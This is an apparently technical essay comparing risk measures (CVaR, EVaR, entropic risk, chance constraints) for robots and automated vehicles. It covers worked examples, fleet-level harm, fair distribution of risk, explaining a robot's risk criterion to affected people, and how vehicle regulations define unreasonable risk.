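| Give to a neighbour | 2 | 3 | 30 | 5.1 | 30 | 9.75 |
| Return to the depot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that minimises either the mean or CVaR at α = 0.4 gives the parcel to the neighbour. If it minimises CVaR with α below about 0.39, it takes the parcel back to the depot. At α = 0.1 it does this every time nobody is home, although nine recipients in ten would much prefer the neighbour. Combining CVaR at α = 0.1 with the mean changes this only if the mean has at least 74% of the weight.

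The robot becomes too cautious because each useful option is bad for somebody, while returning the parcel is only mildly annoying for everyone. Adding more possible goals tends to make this worse, since a careful designer who thinks of another way a neighbour could be the wrong choice adds another reason to return the parcel. The result also assumes that failing to deliver carries a penalty of 10 for everybody. If the parcel contained medicine, returning it could be the most dangerous option.

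One remedy is to measure regret, which is how much worse an option is than the best one for a given kind of recipient. Returning the parcel then has a regret of 10 for a recipient who cares about speed, 7 for one who cares about theft and 5 for one who cares about privacy, so it no longer looks equally harmless to all of them. If the robot uses this measure, it chooses the neighbour at any α above about 0.29. Brown and colleagues offer a related method, which compares the robot's performance with the demonstrator's.

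Asking the recipient helps more. If the robot sends a message at a cost of 1 and then follows the answer, the total cost is 1, 4 or 6, depending on what the recipient cares about. The mean falls to 2.4 and the CVaR at α = 0.1 falls to 6, so asking is the best choice for both a risk-neutral robot and a very cautious one. Asking works only if the recipient replies while the robot is still at the door.

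## Which way of measuring risk fits which harm?

An undelivered parcel and a hospitalised pedestrian are very different harms, and there is little reason to expect one risk functional to suit both. Wang and Chapman concluded from their survey that researchers had only a limited understanding of which functional is more useful for which application. They asked for more experiments that compare functionals, but few have appeared since. Most studies compare CVaR with the average, or one value of α with another, which can show whether caution helps but not which kind of caution to choose. Without that evidence, a designer has to start from the nature of the harm.

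### Features of the harm

| Feature | Example | Functional it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Happens or does not | Touching a person | Chance constraint |
| Varies in severity | Speed of an impact | CVaR of the severity |
| Can be reduced but not prevented | Sewer overflow in a storm | CVaR of the damage |
| Equally bad in both directions | Drifting left or right of a path | Mean-variance, or entropic risk with a small λ |
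| Frequent and reversible | Short delays | Mean |
| Irreversible | Death, loss of the only robot | CVaR with a small α |
| Poorly known tail | New surroundings | EVaR or a Wasserstein ambiguity set |

If a harm causes a fixed loss K with probability p, the choice of risk measure hardly matters. The CVaR is Kp/α while p is below α, and K once p reaches α. Every monotone, law-invariant risk measure rates a 2% chance of the harm as at least as risky as a 1% chance. A chance constraint follows the same order and is easier to state.

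A chance constraint limits how often harm occurs, but doesn't account for its severity. Suppose one robot touches somebody on 2% of its trips, at 0.3 m/s, and another does so on 1% of its trips, at 3 m/s. A chance constraint favours the second robot, although each of its impacts carries 100 times as much energy, because energy grows with the square of the speed. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of the squared speed is 0.036 for the first robot and 1.8 for the second. One machine may also need more than one measure of risk. For a car, Wang and Chapman suggest penalising the variance of its distance from its path during an ordinary drive, but in a collision, penalising the highest acceleration that people experience, because that acceleration determines their injuries.

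Some harms happen whatever the machine does. If a storm is heavy enough to overflow a drainage system at every pump setting, the probability of an overflow is 1 under every policy, so it cannot help the controller choose between them. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, recommend CVaR for stormwater. Stormwater regulations often require adequate performance in a 10-year or 100-year storm, which is a requirement about quantiles, and CVaR expresses the result in cubic feet of water.

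Overflow volume is an imperfect measure of harm. Smith and Chapman mention a belief that rare, large overflows do disproportionate ecological damage. Within the tail, CVaR treats an even chance of 1,000 cubic feet or nothing as equal to a certain 500 cubic feet. If damage grows with the square of the volume, the gamble has twice the expected damage. A designer can correct this by converting volume into damage before computing CVaR.

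Similarly, when a vehicle can no longer meet its safety limit, the controller can use a slack variable to penalise the amount by which CVaR exceeds that limit. The penalty still favours the less harmful command.

Variance suits deviations that are equally bad in both directions, but only if they are recorded with a sign, as in "20 cm to the left of the path". If the designer records only the distance from the path, smaller is always better, yet the variance of that distance penalises a robot for being unusually close. Smith and Chapman consider entropic risk a natural choice for heating and cooling because comfort is subjective, people want small and steady deviations, and an office can close if the cooling fails.

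The mean is usually enough for short delays, which are frequent and reversible and tend to even out over many trips. If losing a robot ends its mission, the designer should first add the value of the lost work to the cost. Even then, the designer has a reason to allow for more error in the probabilities when a harm is irreversible, because it cannot be undone if the model turns out to have underestimated its probability. In CVaR, this means using a smaller α.

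When the tail is poorly known, the designer has to decide which kind of error to guard against. CVaR guards against understated probabilities by scaling them up, so it cannot account for a harm to which the model gives zero probability. EVaR has the same limitation. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* illustrates this with a model that gives zero probability to falling off a cliff. The fall still had zero probability under an ambiguity set based on relative entropy, but 40% under a Wasserstein set, which lets probability move to any outcome with a penalty that depends on distance. Both sets had a radius of 0.25, but in different units, so the size of the gap is not meaningful, only the fact that one probability is zero and the other is not. A Wasserstein set also requires the designer to define how far a fall is from safe ground.

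### What the comparisons found

Smith and Chapman compared entropic risk with CVaR on a room heater and on a stormwater system with two tanks and a pump. They computed policies at several levels of caution and simulated each one 10 million times from each starting state.

If λ worked as a penalty on variance, raising it would lower the variance and raise the mean. This happened when the room started at 19.8 or 20 °C. From 20.5 to 21.2 °C, it happened only up to a λ of about 1.25 to 1.5, and the effect was trivial. Above that, raising λ increased both the mean and the variance. With the tanks filled to 2 and 5 feet, raising λ always increased both. The range in which λ works as expected depends on the starting state, and engineers do not know it in advance. Smith and Chapman found a consistent trade-off across a wide range only in a linear version of the heater with quadratic costs and Gaussian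 noise.

Caution can make both the mean and the variance of the cost worse. For example, one option costs 10 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing, while another costs 9 or nothing with equal probability. The second has a much higher mean (4.5 against 0.01) and variance (20.25 against 0.1), but a slightly lower maximum cost. Its entropic risk is lower than the first option's once λ exceeds about 6.2.

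CVaR also favours the second option once α falls below about 0.0011, so the problem is not limited to entropic risk. Smith and Chapman did not look for it under CVaR. They tracked the VaR and the average excess over it for the CVaR policies, and found that the excess consistently fell as the VaR rose. As they acknowledge, any fixed cost distribution produces that pattern, so it would appear even if the policy never changed. Their results are a good reason not to treat λ as a weight on variance, but they do not establish that the CVaR policies were better. A fairer test would score both sets of policies on the same statistics.

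*Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) came closer to such a test, using a stormwater system with a valve instead of a pump. The cost was the height of water above the limit, summed over time. Moving from the risk-neutral to the most cautious CVaR policy lowered the CVaR at α = 0.01 by about 0.02 and the mean by about 0.01. Replacing an exponential criterion at a typical level of caution with CVaR brought similar reductions. The valve could do little because the water moved only by gravity, and no functional can help much when the machine has so little control. The mean should not have fallen, because a truly risk-neutral policy has the lowest possible mean. Either the computation was approximate or it minimised a slightly different cost.

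For collisions, *Entropic Value-at-Risk for Inter-Vehicle Collision in Platoons* (Pandey and Motee, 2026) compares VaR, CVaR and EVaR at α = 0.1. It models 11 vehicles driving in a line and adjusting their speeds using slightly delayed messages from one another. The risk for each gap rises as the gap shrinks and becomes infinite at a collision. All three measures fell when more vehicles could communicate directly, and EVaR was always the highest, which is mathematically guaranteed.

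In the model, the gaps are Gaussian, so each measure subtracts a fixed number of standard deviations from the average gap: 1.28 for VaR, 1.75 for CVaR and 2.15 for EVaR. All three therefore rank communication networks in the same order, and the comparison cannot show which measure is right for collisions.

The choice of measure does matter if a regulator or designer sets a fixed limit. With Pandey and Motee's average gap of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the risk is 0.25 under VaR and 0.56 and 0.92 under the other two measures. If the standard deviation doubles, the chance of a collision is about 2%, and the risks become 1.5, 6.4 and infinity. The platoon would then meet a limit of 2 under VaR but exceed it under the other two.

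### How to set α

Researchers often choose α by convention. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes α as user-defined and typically small, such as 0.1. There are at least three ways to justify a particular value.

One way to choose α is to borrow a frequency that people already accept. A 100-year storm has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, which suggests α = 0.01 for a drainage system. But α is hard to interpret without a period. For a robot that makes 20 trips a day, α = 0.01 per trip corresponds to something that happens about once every five days, which is too often to count as a rare disaster.

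Another way to choose α is to estimate how wrong the model could be. If past predictions understated the chance of a collision by a factor of up to five, CVaR at α = 0.2 allows for an error of that size. In the earlier choice between passing a pedestrian fast and giving way, passing fast has the lower average cost until the chance of a collision reaches about 2%, twice the modelled 1%. A robot minimising CVaR therefore gives way once α falls below one half.

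For EVaR, α sets the size of the ambiguity set, which contains every distribution Q within a relative entropy of −ln α from the model P:

EVaR_α(Z) = the maximum of E_Q[Z] over Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ −ln α

D(Q‖P) is the relative entropy, the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. The limit is 0.69 at α = 0.5 and 3.91 at α = 0.02.

The same α allows for much more error under EVaR than under CVaR, so a designer who has found a sensible α for CVaR should not reuse it for EVaR. The modelled chance of a collision in the fast option is 1%. At α = 0.5, CVaR allows for a chance of up to 2%, and EVaR for up to about 28%. At α = 0.02, the figures are 50% and 91%.

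A third way is to change the level as the machine learns. Wang and Chapman suggested updating it during operation according to how accurate the model seems. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* proposes a specific rule. The machine assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses about its surroundings, such as "this driver is aggressive". It then computes the entropy of those probabilities, which is highest when all hypotheses are equally likely and zero when one is certain. It sets the radius of its Wasserstein ambiguity set in proportion to the entropy, so it becomes less cautious as it learns.

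When there are only two outcomes, planning for the worst case in an ambiguity set is equivalent to minimising CVaR with an α that depends on the size of the set. Suppose the model gives a fall a probability of 1%. If the ambiguity set allows that probability to be up to 10 percentage points higher, the planner minimises CVaR at α = 0.09. If the set shrinks to allow only one extra point, α rises to 0.5. Near people, this is easier to defend than raising α whenever a robot is trapped, because the planner becomes less cautious only after the robot gains information.

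In the proposal's main example, a machine crosses a bridge that may be safe or hostile. Sprinting loses 1 point, crawling loses 20, falling loses 1,000, and reaching the far side earns 100. Sprinting leads to a fall only if the bridge is hostile, and crawling always succeeds. The machine crawls until it is 98.3% sure that the bridge is safe, then sprints. But a risk-neutral machine would switch at the same point. The ambiguity set adds the same probability of falling to both actions, even though crawling never leads to a fall in the model, so the two penalties cancel. The example therefore does not show any benefit from the extra caution.

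Tying caution to entropy can also be dangerous. A machine that has become certain of the wrong hypothesis has zero entropy, so it no longer acts cautiously. The same is true if the correct hypothesis was never on its list.

### Does a cautious fleet cause more harm?

The strongest objection to risk-averse optimisation is that its higher average cost adds up over many encounters. Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, and each has 20 encounters a day like the one in the fast-or-slow example. The average cost per encounter is 3.15 for giving way and 2.15 for going fast, so the daily total over 20,000 encounters is about 63,000 for giving way and 43,000 for going fast. If the costs already measure harm correctly, minimising CVaR in every encounter causes 47% more harm than going fast.

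CVaR at α = 0.02 favours slow robots on each trip, but a company that applied it to the whole fleet's daily total would choose fast ones if the encounters were independent. Good and bad luck would then largely cancel out over a day, and the CVaR of the daily total would be roughly 46,000 for the fast fleet and 63,000 for the slow one.

The fast fleet also hits about 200 people a day. Anyone appalled by that may think the cost assigned to a collision should be higher than 100. If it is above 200, giving way also has the lower average cost. The objector can accept this and still argue that a large fleet should minimise the average, once the costs include moral judgements.

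Going fast usually saves 2 per trip, so 50 small savings of time offset one collision in the total. One reply, from moral philosophy, is that small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a grave injury to one. This is a serious reason to reject the total as a measure, but it supports a limit on each person's risk more directly than it supports CVaR, which averages over the worst outcomes regardless of who suffers them.

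Correlated failures are a better reason to use CVaR. Suppose a software fault makes every fast encounter end in a collision on 1% of days, and there are no collisions on other days. The average daily cost is still 43,000, but the CVaR of the daily total at α = 0.02 is now about one million. Hospitals could not treat 20,000 people in a day as well as they could treat 200. A cost function for a single trip leaves out this overload, but the CVaR of the fleet's total cost shows that the collisions are concentrated on a few days.

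The costs and probabilities may also be wrong. If the true chance of a collision is above about 2%, the slow fleet causes less harm on average. This reply is weak for common harms, because a company whose fast fleet had 200 collisions a day would soon know the collision rate very accurately. It is much stronger for rare harms, because if a harm occurs once in a million trips, the company would wait 50 days on average to see the first case, and far longer to estimate the rate.

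Irreversible harm is another reason to start cautiously. A company can speed up a slow fleet after studying the data, but it cannot undo a death caused by driving too fast. This argument weakens as evidence accumulates, so it supports reducing caution over time rather than keeping α permanently small.

The objection therefore holds for frequent, independent harms with well-known rates and agreed costs, for which the average is the better criterion. The case for CVaR is stronger when harms are rare or correlated, but the designer should apply it to the total harm across the fleet, because CVaR calculated separately for each trip cannot distinguish 200 separate accidents from one disaster.

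### Harms with no common scale

Adding up harms as different as a bruise, a dead dog, a broken fence and a late parcel requires deciding how much each counts relative to the others. Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks avoid this by giving each rule its own functional, threshold and priority. Even so, a rulebook cannot satisfy every rule at once. If the speed limit is 65 mph and most traffic moves at 80, a car may increase the risk of an accident whether it obeys the limit or keeps up with traffic.

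The threshold strongly affects the result. Suppose a car is choosing how to merge onto a motorway. In invented units, its first rule limits the CVaR of collision severity to 5, and its second limits the CVaR of the braking it forces on the driver behind to 2.

| Plan | Collision risk | Braking risk | Excess over the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0 and 2 |
| B | 4 | 2.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| C | 5.1 | 0 | 0.1 and 0 |

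The car chooses B. Plans A and B both satisfy the collision rule, so the braking rule decides between them, even though A has a quarter of B's collision risk. Plan C loses because it exceeds the collision limit by 0.1, and no improvement under a lower-priority rule can make up for that. If the collision limit were 3, the car would choose A. The thresholds stop the car from sacrificing everything else for tiny gains in safety, but they also settle much of the trade-off between harms that an exchange rate would have settled.

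Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, developed an algorithm that searches for the best policy under such rules:

1. Put all the rules in a single order of priority.
2. Divide the range of possible policies into boxes and compute the risk at the centre of each box.
3. Use a known limit on how fast the risk can change to bound it across the whole box, and discard boxes that cannot contain a best policy for the current rule.
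4. Split the remaining boxes to sharpen the bounds, then pass the surviving policies to the next rule.

An engineer can stop the search at any time and get a policy with a guaranteed bound on how far it falls short under each rule. Wongpiromsarn tested the method on an artificial problem and on a simulated motorway merge, with CVaR rules for collisions, braking by the car behind, following distance and comfort.

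The computation needed for the search grows quickly with the number of adjustable parameters. Halving the width of every box takes 4 times as many boxes with two parameters and 256 times as many with eight. The first step also removes part of the appeal of rulebooks. A rulebook may leave the safety of property and the safety of animals unranked, but the algorithm needs an order. Either order yields a policy that is optimal under the original rulebook, so somebody still has to choose between the two harms, and may do so without noticing.

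### Who carries the risk

VaR, CVaR, EVaR and entropic risk are all law-invariant, meaning they depend only on the cost distribution. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restricts its analysis to functionals of this kind. Such functionals do not account for how risk is divided among people. Suppose each encounter with a delivery robot carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury. A resident who meets the robot twice a day has a 0.73% chance of injury over a year, and a visitor who meets it once has a 0.001% chance. The robot's cost distribution is the same whether it meets one resident 730 times or 730 visitors once each, so these functionals assign the same risk to both cases.

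Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead calculated a separate risk for each road user. Their planner generates many possible trajectories and multiplies the probability of each collision by the harm it would do. Harm is scored from 0 to 1 with a formula, fitted to US crash records, that estimates the chance of serious injury from the speeds, masses, angle and point of impact. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s, so the collision is far more dangerous for the pedestrian. The researchers deliberately left age and gender out of the formula.

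The planner combines five principles:

- *Lowest overall risk.* It minimises the average risk across road users.
- *Equality.* It penalises the average difference in risk between pairs of people.
- *Priority for the worst-off.* It penalises the most severe harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability.
- *Responsibility.* It gives somewhat less weight to the risk of people who create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.
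- *Maximum acceptable risk.* It rejects trajectories above a risk limit if an acceptable alternative exists. If none exists, it ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk.

Each principle can be defended, but they can produce odd results together. The table applies the first two, with equal weights, to two trajectories.

| Trajectory | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Average | Average difference | Sum |
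|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 5% | 2.33% | 2.67% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

The planner ranks the two options equally if the most severe possible injury is the same in both, even though B is worse for two people and better for nobody. With a slightly larger weight on equality, it would choose B, which breaks monotonicity in the same way as mean-variance does.

The responsibility principle is meant partly to discourage pedestrians from relying on the car to stop when they step into the road. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the principle would treat someone running for their life the same way as someone who was careless.

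Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that did not consider risk. They left out responsibility because the simulated traffic did not react to the car, and weighted the other principles equally. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner gave pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the car much lower risks than the selfish planner did, while the car's own risk was similar. However, the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists from accidents in the simulations was about the same under both planners. They attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The evidence for the main benefit to vulnerable people therefore comes from the planner's own risk estimates.

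Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that such a planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead may have calculated that the gap is safe, but the other driver doesn't know this. They also report that critics have accused Geisslinger and colleagues of taking some principles out of context and combining ones that can conflict.

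Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about what the car will do next. It can minimise the risk to the car ("egoistic"), the risk to everyone else ("altruistic") or the average of the two ("collective"). They compared the three settings in 683 scenarios. Under the collective setting, the car's risk was 7.5% to 8.7% higher than under the egoistic one, while the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. The altruistic setting had the highest overall risk because it put so much risk on the car.

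The collective car did not always drive more cautiously. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but waited for a wider gap when they could not.

These percentages again come from the planner's own risk estimates, not from injuries. The other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set the drivers' uncertainty by hand at three levels. Both planners also measure each person's risk as an average, multiplying the probability of a collision by its severity. Neither study tested whether limiting the CVaR for each person would distribute the risk differently. For the resident who meets the robot every day, that limit would have to cover the whole year's encounters.

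## Can the risk criterion be explained to the people it affects?

A resident who meets a delivery robot twice a day did not choose its risk criterion, but an explanation could help them predict what the robot will do, object to how it weighs harms, or know when to stop it. The explanation could cover the criterion (such as CVaR), its parameter (such as α = 0.02) or a particular decision (why the robot gave way just now), which can be hard to explain even when the criterion is easy to state.

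### The criterion and its parameter

Wang and Chapman attribute CVaR's growing popularity partly to its intuitive interpretation. The table explains each functional in plain language, with α = 0.02 where it applies.

| Functional | Reading of the number | Meaning of the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | The cost that at most 2% of trips exceed | A share of trips |
| CVaR | The average cost of the worst 2% of trips | A share of trips |
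| Mean-variance | The average cost plus a charge for spread | A weight that changes with the unit of cost |
| Entropic risk | The certain cost that the robot treats as equally bad | A rate that changes with the unit of cost |
| EVaR | An upper limit on the CVaR at the same α | The size of an ambiguity set |
| Nested CVaR | None for a whole trip | A share of cases at each step |

VaR and CVaR are the easiest criteria to explain, but the listener has to know what α is a share of, because the worst 2% of trips is very different from the worst 2% of control cycles. The notation can also mislead. Majumdar and Pavone describe CVaR as an average over the "upper (1 − α)-tail", meaning the tail above the 1 − α quantile. In the example of the robot that can pass a pedestrian fast or give way, someone who took this to mean the worst 98% of cases would calculate a CVaR of about 2.2 for going fast, instead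 of 52.5.

*ACReL* (2021), which applies CVaR to reinforcement learning, says that CVaR is easy to understand for non-experts who might help design a safety-critical system. This claim needs to be tested with non-experts. It also concerns people who can ask the designers questions, whereas a pedestrian may have only a second or two to understand the criterion.

With entropic parameter λ, an outcome's weight doubles with every (ln 2)/λ units of cost. At λ = 0.1, it doubles every 6.9 units, so a collision with a cost of 100 has about 20,000 times the weight of an uneventful pass with a cost of 1, before multiplying by their probabilities. This description is exact, but engineers often describe λ as a weight on variance, an approximation that fails for long-tailed costs such as those of the fast option.

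This explanation is correct but hard to picture, and the value of λ depends on the unit of cost, whereas CVaR's α does not. The parameter is also defined in different ways. Wang and Chapman would write λ = 0.1 as θ = −0.2.

For a single step, nested CVaR can be explained plainly as the average over the worst share α of what could happen next. Over a whole trip, it becomes an average over bad cases of averages over bad cases, with another layer for each step. An engineer could instead describe it as an allowance for underestimated probabilities. An α of 0.5 sounds mild, but it allows for an outcome being up to twice as likely as estimated at each step, and for a sequence of 20 steps being up to about a million times as likely.

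### Explaining one decision

CVaR makes single decisions fairly easy to explain because, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes, it is an average under changed probabilities. Cases in the tail count 1/α times, and the rest do not count at all. At α = 0.02, the calculation for going fast is:

| Outcome | Cost | Modelled chance | Weight in the CVaR | Contribution |
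|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneventful pass | 1 | 95% | 0% | 0 |
| Pedestrian jumps aside | 5 | 4% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Collision | 100 | 1% | 50% | 50 |

The collision contributes 50 of the total of 52.5. For giving way, the worst 2% consists entirely of outcomes with a penalty of 6, such as a long delay. A screen could therefore show a collision and a near miss for one option and a long delay for giving way, which are the outcomes that determined the choice.

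The screen should also show the original probabilities. Somebody who saw only the 50% weight might think the robot would hit a pedestrian on every second pass. A clearer message would be that the model predicts one collision and four near misses in 100 passes like this one.

A controller that samples possible futures can display the samples in its tail. But if it uses few samples, the display may change completely from one control cycle to the next. The display also omits anything missing from the prediction model, which would include children running after a ball if the model didn't account for them.

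Other functionals are harder to break down in this way. For entropic risk at λ = 0.1, the corresponding weights put 99.5% on the collision, and the average cost under those weights is also about 99.5. The formula then subtracts 45.5 for how far the weights depart from the model, which gives the score of 54.0. An accurate display would have to explain that subtraction. VaR scores the fast option at 5, the cost of a near miss, so a display of the outcome that set the score would leave out the collision.

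Someone who asks why the robot gave way may really want to know why it did not go fast. A contrastive explanation answers by naming a change that would have reversed the decision. With everything else the same, going fast would have won if:

- the chance of a collision had been below about 1 in 4,750, instead of 1 in 100;
- a collision had cost less than 7, instead of 100; or
- α had been above one half, instead of 0.02.

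These statements also show how firm the decision was, since each number would have to change a great deal to alter it. An engineer might dispute the collision rate, a resident the cost of a collision, and a regulator the value of α. If the designer displayed only the statement about the collision rate, the decision would look purely factual, although the other two numbers depend partly on value judgements.

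### When the robot acts differently in the same place

The risk criterion is hardest to explain when the robot minimises static CVaR, because its best action can depend on costs it has already incurred. In the earlier crossing example with α = 0.5, the robot's best policy is to wait for the signal after a clear stretch of pavement but to go at once after roadworks. A driver at the crossing sees the same robot, signal and traffic in both cases, so cannot tell which action to expect.

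An engineer can explain the difference by saying that the robot has a cost budget of 10 for the trip and is penalised only for cost above that. After a clear stretch, the robot has the whole budget left, so it can wait. After roadworks, the budget is used up and every further unit of cost is penalised, so the robot takes the option with the lower average cost.

This explanation is complete and fairly short, but it requires the robot to record its running cost, because a log of positions and speeds would not show why it went. The driver may also understand the explanation and still reject it. The chance that a driver has to brake hard is 10% in both cases, and the only difference is that the robot is already late, which people seldom accept as an excuse from human drivers.

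Nested and entropic policies avoid the problem because their actions do not depend on the cost so far. The designer therefore has to choose between static CVaR, which gives a total that is easy to explain, and nested CVaR, which gives actions that are easier to explain. Actions that are easier to explain seem more valuable when the robot works near strangers who have to anticipate it, since they see its actions but never its total.

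### What user studies have tested

A plain explanation helps only if people can use the numbers in it. Under the standard version of cumulative prospect theory, people's choices give a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 4%. CVaR at α = 0.02 gives a 1% chance of collision a weight of 50%, so somebody who reads the display correctly may still find the robot far too timid. These weights describe how people choose, however, and do not measure how well they understand probabilities. A tail average is probably harder to understand than a probability, because people have to imagine the worst 2% of trips and then average within that group. The most relevant user studies do not test whether lay readers can do this.

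User studies measure some of the relevant outcomes. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive near an automated car that was merging. They encountered three versions of its controller and rated their comfort, their trust and how well they could anticipate the car. The versions differed in how they balanced being transparent with influencing the driver, but the study did not compare different ways of treating rare harm.

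*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) tests ways for a robot to signal its intentions near pedestrians. Each participant watched ten videos of about ten seconds each, chose what the robot would do next from a list, and rated their confidence and their trust in the robot. Asking about prediction and confidence separately is useful because an explanation could make people more confident without making them more accurate. The driving study's rating of how well people could anticipate the car cannot detect this.

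A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) addresses risk attitudes more directly. The researchers trained one robot policy for risk-averse partners and another for risk-seeking ones, then paired each with people of both kinds to see how a mismatch affected trust. Teams took more risks when the person was risk-averse and fewer when the person was risk-seeking, which suggests that the robot acted against its partner's preferences.

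However, the researchers created these attitudes by telling some participants to expect a high chance of a large penalty and others a low chance of a small one. Someone who minimises the average cost would also become more careful after hearing the first message. The study therefore shows what happens when a robot misjudges how carefully its partner will act, whatever the reason for the partner's caution.

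None of these studies tests the criterion itself, so they provide no evidence that telling people a robot's CVaR, or its α, improves their predictions, makes their trust more accurate or helps them intervene at the right moment. The crossing would be a demanding test, because people should predict both actions if they receive the budget explanation but can only guess without it.

### What the rules for automated vehicles ask for

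Regulators have mostly written their criteria in words, and the same vehicle can pass under one reading and fail under another. Suppose that careful human drivers and an automated car have these invented crash rates over some fixed distance:

| | Careful human drivers | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a minor crash (cost 10) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a severe crash (cost 100) | 0.1% | 0.15% |
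| Mean cost | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Chance of any crash | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| CVaR, α = 0.002 | 55 | 77.5 |

The automated car crashes less often and does less harm on average, but its worst cases are worse. It could also break a limit on single events by hitting somebody a careful driver would have avoided.

The technical standards allow more than one way to calculate risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, trace the usual engineering definition of risk, the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, to ISO/IEC Guide 51. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives the mean, but CVaR also combines them. ISO 26262, the standard for failures in vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of "unreasonable" risk, which also leaves the method of combination open.

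The EU's definition of unreasonable risk for driverless vehicles is closest to an average. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as an "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users that is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives a suggested target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. For 1,000 vehicles that each run ten hours a day, that is about one death every 1,000 days. Because the target is a mean rate, ten crashes that kill one person each count the same as one crash that kills ten. Manufacturers may use other metrics if they can show that these lead to an absence of unreasonable risk, so a tail average could qualify.

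The same regulation also sets requirements for single events. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. These worst-case requirements apply within the stated bounds, however rare such a crossing is. The regulation also forbids protecting people outside the vehicle less than people inside it. A functional that depends only on the distribution of total harm cannot express that rule.

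An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), goes further for cars that park themselves, which must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path, at a maximum speed of 30 km/h. Read literally, this is a worst-case rule with almost no limit on the situations it covers. It is more realistic in a car park than on a road, but a car braking at 6 m/s² from 30 km/h needs nearly 6 m to stop, and somebody can step out closer than that.

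Germany's rules mix several criteria. Nolte and colleagues found one provision that withdraws a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", which would in effect prohibit automated vehicles. Another allows the general risk typical of local traffic, and a third requires automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers. Nolte and colleagues consider the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 more consistent. It requires safety principles that aim for a level "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". This wording does not specify whether to compare averages, tails or single events. The Act also calls for an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", which is close to a chance constraint. At the time of their review in February 2025, Nolte and colleagues knew of no detailed rules to implement the Act.

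UN Regulation No. 157 also combines two readings of the risk criterion. Adopted in 2021, it covers cars that drive themselves in limited conditions and can hand control back to a driver. It compares the overall level of risk with that of a competent and careful driver, which suggests an average. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation also uses models of human drivers to identify preventable motorway situations, in which the system should avoid an accident. This sets a limit for each event, based on what the modelled driver could avoid.

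The broader UN Regulation No. 185 followed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* summarises its two main requirements: a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it must not create unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers show this through a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, and that the rules do not prescribe fixed test procedures. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles' performance after deployment, UN News (2026) reports.

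Proposed guidance makes the flexibility explicit. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would use the competent and careful driver as a general comparator and have manufacturers explain how they apply it, without favouring any approach in advance. A manufacturer could use data on a population of drivers to compare averages, or a model of a reference driver to compare individual events. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, would have manufacturers judge whether a performance problem is an unreasonable risk by analysing its frequency and severity, but it gives no rule for combining these two components of risk.

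Developers therefore have to decide much of the meaning themselves. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, does this by reviewing the remaining risk of each new deployment. The definitions and tests above mostly require a comparison with human drivers, plus limits on some individual events. None requires a tail average, though several would permit one.

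### The banking precedent

Banking regulators have gone further and specified a risk metric. Majumdar and Pavone cite the Basel Committee's 2014 decision to measure market risk with CVaR, which bankers call expected shortfall, instead of VaR. They think regulators might one day require "officially-approved" risk metrics for robots too.

The level of a risk functional can matter as much as the choice of functional. If losses follow a bell curve, VaR at α = 0.01 and CVaR at α = 0.025 are both about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so switching between them would change almost nothing. Switching matters when the tail is heavier.

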